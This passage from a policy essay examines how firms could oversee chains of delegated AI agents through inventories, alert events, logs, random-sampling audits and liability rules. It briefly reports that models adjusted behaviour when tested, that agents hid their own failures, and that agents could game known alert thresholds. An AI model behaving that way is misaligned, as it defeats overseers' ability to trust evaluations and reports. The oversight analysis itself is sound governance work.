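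The inventory is probably the most practical part of the duty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that agreement so far is strongest on using identity credentials to attribute agents' actions, and that the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature. But *Visibility into AI Agents* noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. The firm would have to rely on its vendors to declare their sub-agents, and some declarations would be wrong.

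Technical limits can make an undeclared subcontractor less dangerous. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a scheme in which an agent that delegates work passes on only the permissions the smaller task requires, and each company in the chain can add further restrictions. The travel vendor's agent might receive permission to reserve one room for one named employee, at no more than €200 a night, with no corporate discounts. The discount restriction would work only if the hotel's system recognised it.

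The travel vendor may still refuse to name the booking vendor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that an intermediary monitor its supplier and send the client a signed report, and that an independent body certify the monitoring. The signature would prove who wrote the report but not that it was true, so without certification the firm would have little more than the travel vendor's word. Alternatively, the travel vendor could give the booking vendor's name to an independent body, which would disclose it to the firm if something went wrong.

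### Events that require an investigation

German officials needed detailed guidance to explain what counts as an actual indication of harm at an indirect supplier. For software, a law could list events that require an investigation. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that companies running agents automatically flag certain events as they happen, including leaks of sensitive information, payments above a set amount and the use of many sub-agents. The company could then pause the agent until the user confirms their approval, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

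In the travel example, those companies are the vendors. A duty on their customer would need a somewhat different list, which might include:

- a complaint from a hotel or anyone else the agents dealt with
- a receipt that contradicts something the firm knows, such as who employs the traveller
- an agent's use of a tool or subcontractor that the inventory does not allow
- missing or altered records
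- an unannounced change to the model behind a sub-agent
- a price far below the usual one.

The last event would produce many false alarms. Suppose the firm makes 10,000 bookings a year, 100 of which contain a false claim, and an alert for low prices goes off for 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Of the 575 alerts, 80, or 14 percent, would be real. A 14 percent chance can be enough to start the duty under the German guidance, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that people may ignore alerts that come too often. A program that compares employers' names should therefore make the first inquiry and send an employee only the cases that don't match.

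A published list could also help a dishonest vendor avoid setting off an alert. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, discusses automatic cut-offs that stop agents from exhausting a shared resource. It recommends hiding the trigger conditions from participants so that their agents cannot game them. A law could likewise publish the kinds of event that set off an alert and let each operator hide its exact thresholds from its vendors.

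Harm sometimes results even when every agent stays within its instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that in some attacks, every component may operate within its specification. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that models that evaluators judged safe individually can cause harm in combination. For example, one travel agent might compile a list of companies with special hotel rates, and another might fill in the employer field from whatever list it receives. Neither breaks a rule, but the hotel loses €120. The list of events therefore needs to cover harmful results, such as the hotel's complaint, as well as an agent's misconduct.

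### Records that settle what the firm should have known

Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, and a court could also use them to decide what the firm should have known. As Kolt points out, designers can make AI agents, unlike human agents, produce detailed records of their activities automatically. The firm would keep the instructions its orchestrator sent, the permissions it granted and the original outputs, with times and agent IDs. The orchestrator's own summary would not be enough, since it might leave out the chemical company.

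The firm would then count as knowing whatever a reasonable search of these records would reveal. To discourage the firm from deleting records, a court could presume that a missing record contained the warning sign unless the firm proved otherwise.

How long the firm should keep its logs depends on how long the harm takes to surface. Some effects appear only after an agent has stopped running, so *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that logs may have to be kept long after that. But some cloud providers offer business customers services with almost no logging, and in 2024 Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Logs kept for that long would not have helped OpenAI trace its agent's visit to the Australian Medicare site. For hotel bookings, a year might be reasonable, because the chemical company may not notice the extra guests until it reviews its annual account.

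Longer retention makes the privacy objection stronger. If agents do much of a person's work, information about the agents is close to information about the person, and governments or companies could use it for surveillance. *Visibility into AI Agents* recommends giving each party only as much detail and as many records as it needs, and in some cases requiring a third party's approval before anyone sees a user's identity. An inspector looking for false employers needs the employer field and the receipt, but not the name of the employee who went to Lisbon or the reason for the trip.

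Where inspection would expose trade secrets, a vendor could instead use a zero-knowledge proof. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes this cryptographic method, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data in it. In principle, the booking vendor could prove that the employer it named to the hotel was the one it had been given, and keep everything else private. Such proofs add cost and delay, A2A has no standard place for them, and they protect only against lies that someone anticipated.

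### How many random checks are enough?

The firm could respond to every listed event and still miss the false employer, because the Lisbon trip went smoothly and nobody complained. It therefore also needs to check some tasks it has no reason to suspect.

Suppose a share f of tasks contains a violation, and a check recognises a violation with chance d when it meets one. A random check then finds a violation with probability f·d and finds nothing with probability 1 − f·d. The chance that n checks in a row all find nothing is (1 − f·d)^n, if the tasks are independent of each other. The chance of finding at least one violation is whatever remains:

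1 − (1 − f·d)^n

The table assumes that 1 percent of tasks contain a violation.

| Random checks | A check recognises half of violations (d = 0.5) | It recognises a tenth (d = 0.1) | It recognises none (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 10% | 0% |
| 300 | 78% | 26% | 0% |
| 600 | 95% | 45% | 0% |

The firm needs about 3 ÷ (f·d) checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, where f is the rate of violations and d is the chance that a check recognises one. If violations are ten times rarer, or a check is a tenth as likely to recognise them, the firm needs ten times as many checks.

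The last column matters most for a contract. If the vendors send only a confirmation that omits the employer, the firm cannot identify the employer even by reading every confirmation. It must therefore agree on access before it delegates the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the parties settle in advance how often an agent reports, who may inspect the data and what stays private. It also suggests extending A2A so that a request specifies the evidence the client will require. A vendor that could not supply it would have to decline the job.

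Finding one violation is much easier than finding them all. If 100 of the firm's 10,000 bookings contain a false claim, a sample of 600 will include about six of them, and the checks will detect about three. The other 97 will remain, so a single discovery should count as a listed event and start a wider search. If the 600 checks find nothing, the firm can be fairly confident only that fewer than 1 percent of its bookings contain a false claim, which could still mean almost 100 bookings.

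The calculation also assumes that the firm has an independent 50 percent chance of recognising each violation. But a vendor's agent may repeat one kind of violation, which the firm's method either always catches or always misses. If those two cases are equally likely, the chance of finding anything after 600 checks is just under 50 percent, and more checks hardly raise it. A firm does better to vary its methods, for instance by reading some receipts and asking a few hotels what they were told, than to repeat one method more often.

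Cost is a weaker objection to sampling than to inspecting everything. If each check takes €5 worth of an employee's time, 600 checks cost €3,000 a year, or 30 cents for each of the 10,000 bookings. Checking completed trips also delays nobody. Requiring approval before an action can cause delays, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Reid and colleagues recommend prior approval for irreversible or high-value transactions, partly because a company cannot on its own reverse a commitment to another organisation.

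Competition could still push vendors to skip checks to save time and money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore calls for safety floors, which are mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. These floors protect careful vendors from being undercut, but someone has to decide which tasks need them.

A small operator may not have enough tasks to sample. A firm that makes 200 bookings a year could check every one and have only a 63 percent chance of finding a violation. Three such firms that used the same vendor and pooled their checks would have a 95 percent chance. Pooling makes sense because a vendor runs many copies of an agent from one design, so a fault that harms one customer's bookings probably affects the others'. The law could let small operators meet their duty by contributing to a shared audit.

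Shared audits can give false assurance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them at all. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, which suggests that the certificate appealed most to untrustworthy companies. An authority could guard against this by measuring d directly. It could plant 50 bookings with known false claims among the records that an auditor receives and count how many the auditor reports. An auditor that reports 25 has a d of about 0.5, while one that reports none is issuing certificates without effective checks.

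### Agents that nobody can inspect

A firm that must answer for everything in its records has a reason to choose a vendor that supplies few records. To prevent this, the duty must make such vendors' agents less useful.

A duty to inspect sub-agents need not ban closed agents, meaning those a customer cannot inspect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes graduated authority, under which agents that have earned little trust face spending caps and mandatory oversight. The same approach could apply to closed agents. A closed booking agent might search for rooms and quote prices, but an inspectable agent or an employee would make the reservation. The closed agent would receive no personal data and could not delegate further.

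A vendor that wanted more authority for its closed agent could accept more liability instead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls this a liability firebreak. At a set point in the chain, an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further along or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. Software cannot pay damages, so the vendor would have to cover them, perhaps by depositing money in advance. The hotel would then have somebody to collect from, but the firm would still not know what the agent did. That may be acceptable for harm that money repairs easily, such as a lost €120. It works poorly for a recruiting agent that rejects people for their age, because applicants who never learn the reason will not make a claim.

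These limits would hurt new vendors most, because their methods may be their only asset and they cannot afford large deposits. An independent auditor bound to secrecy could inspect a vendor's agent on behalf of all its customers, subject to the same planted tests.

### Reporting a problem without taking the blame

Companies have good reasons not to disclose their agents' failures. Reid and colleagues found that public databases mostly contain dramatic cases, while the subtler failures that companies discover internally go unreported. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to invest too little in tools for reporting and monitoring incidents because much of the benefit goes to others. They think this may justify government support.

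*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation, so a company can share what went wrong without damaging its reputation. A duty to inspect could borrow two more protections from other fields. A report would not count as an admission of fault, and a firm that reported a problem before outsiders exposed it would pay a lower fine or none. The firm should still pay the hotel its €120, so these protections would not remove the firm's main cost.

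The firm could pass that cost to the vendor whose agent lied. Under the earlier assumptions, with false claims in 2 percent of bookings, looking cost the firm €2.50 per booking, almost all of which went to hotels, and not looking cost 22 cents. Suppose the travel vendor must reimburse the firm for any false claim that the firm itself finds and reports, but not for those that outsiders expose.

Looking: €0.10 + 0.02 × €0 = €0.10

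Not looking: 0.02 × 0.01 × €1,120 = €0.22

The firm now saves money by looking, as long as reimbursement covers all but about €6 of each €120. The supermarket could rarely count on such reimbursement, because a farm that underpays its pickers may have no money to hand over.

If vendors refuse such terms, the law must rely on penalties for skipping the checks. A firm that ignores 10,000 bookings saves about €22,800 compared with one that checks and corrects them all. If an authority examines one firm in twenty, the fine would have to be about €456,000 to cancel that saving, which is harsh for missing hotel-booking paperwork. Securing reimbursement is therefore worth considerable effort.

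A cautious lawyer might object that supervision creates liability. The more closely the firm controls the travel vendor's agent, the more easily the hotel can argue that the agent was acting for the firm. Prodigy, an online service, lost its case for a similar reason, because it moderated its message boards. The law could address this by stating that inspecting a sub-agent does not make the firm responsible for what the agent did, although the firm might be responsible if it ignores what the inspection reveals.

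That still leaves the hotel with several companies to pursue. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability could help, because the hotel could claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. This helps only after a court has decided who is responsible, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* finds little case law on what users and developers should expect of their agents.

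### Where the comparison with supply chains fails

Some kinds of inspection are easier with software than on a farm. The supermarket's inspector has to travel and sees only one day of the season, whereas a program can check every receipt as it arrives. Reid and colleagues include supplier due diligence and audit trails among the existing practices that organisations can extend to agents.

They also identify limits to the comparison. Failures among agents can spread faster than a person can intervene, one flaw can appear in every copy at once, and an agent has no job to lose. Agents also change more suddenly than farms do. A farm that passed an inspection in June will probably have the same owner in July, but a vendor can replace the model behind its agent overnight. Each replacement makes earlier checks less informative, so the firm would have to start a new sample.

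Farms and agents can both behave better under inspection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which advanced models recognised that they were being tested or adjusted their behaviour to the test. The random checks above partly avoid this problem, because they examine ordinary tasks after completion and the agent cannot know which ones the firm will choose. Tests before deployment are more vulnerable to it. Reid and colleagues describe one countermeasure, in which testers change only what an agent's instructions say about whether anyone is watching, and compare the results. The firm would need the vendors' cooperation to do this. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make joint testing difficult, and suggest that governments could help arrange it.

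The greatest difference from a supply chain is that an agent chain has no pickers who might tell a union, a journalist or a complaints line what has happened. The booking agent earns no wages and has no reason to complain, and the hotel that loses money may take the chemical company's discount at face value. Outsiders are therefore less likely to expose the harm, so a duty triggered by complaints is weaker here.

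*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that agents could report on other agents. The hotel's booking agent, for example, might notice that one employer's name keeps appearing with guests who pay from another company's account. But agents could also flood a reporting system with false or trivial reports, and in experiments they have hidden their own failures. Their reports would therefore give a human investigator useful leads but weak proof.

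Even an operator that did everything in the table would see only its own tasks. If a thousand hotels each lose €120 to the same agent, no single customer's records reveal the pattern. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risk. It argues that regulators need information about the whole system that no company can obtain alone. Someone would have to combine the operators' reports, as an industry database does for suppliers.

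Chains like the one in the Lisbon example are also still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that businesses rarely set out to connect agents with one another. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with its suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human. So there is little evidence about how many delegated tasks contain a violation, and the 1 percent in the sampling calculation is a guess. Operators could start with the inventory and the records, which cost the least, and use their first few hundred checks to replace that guess with an estimate.
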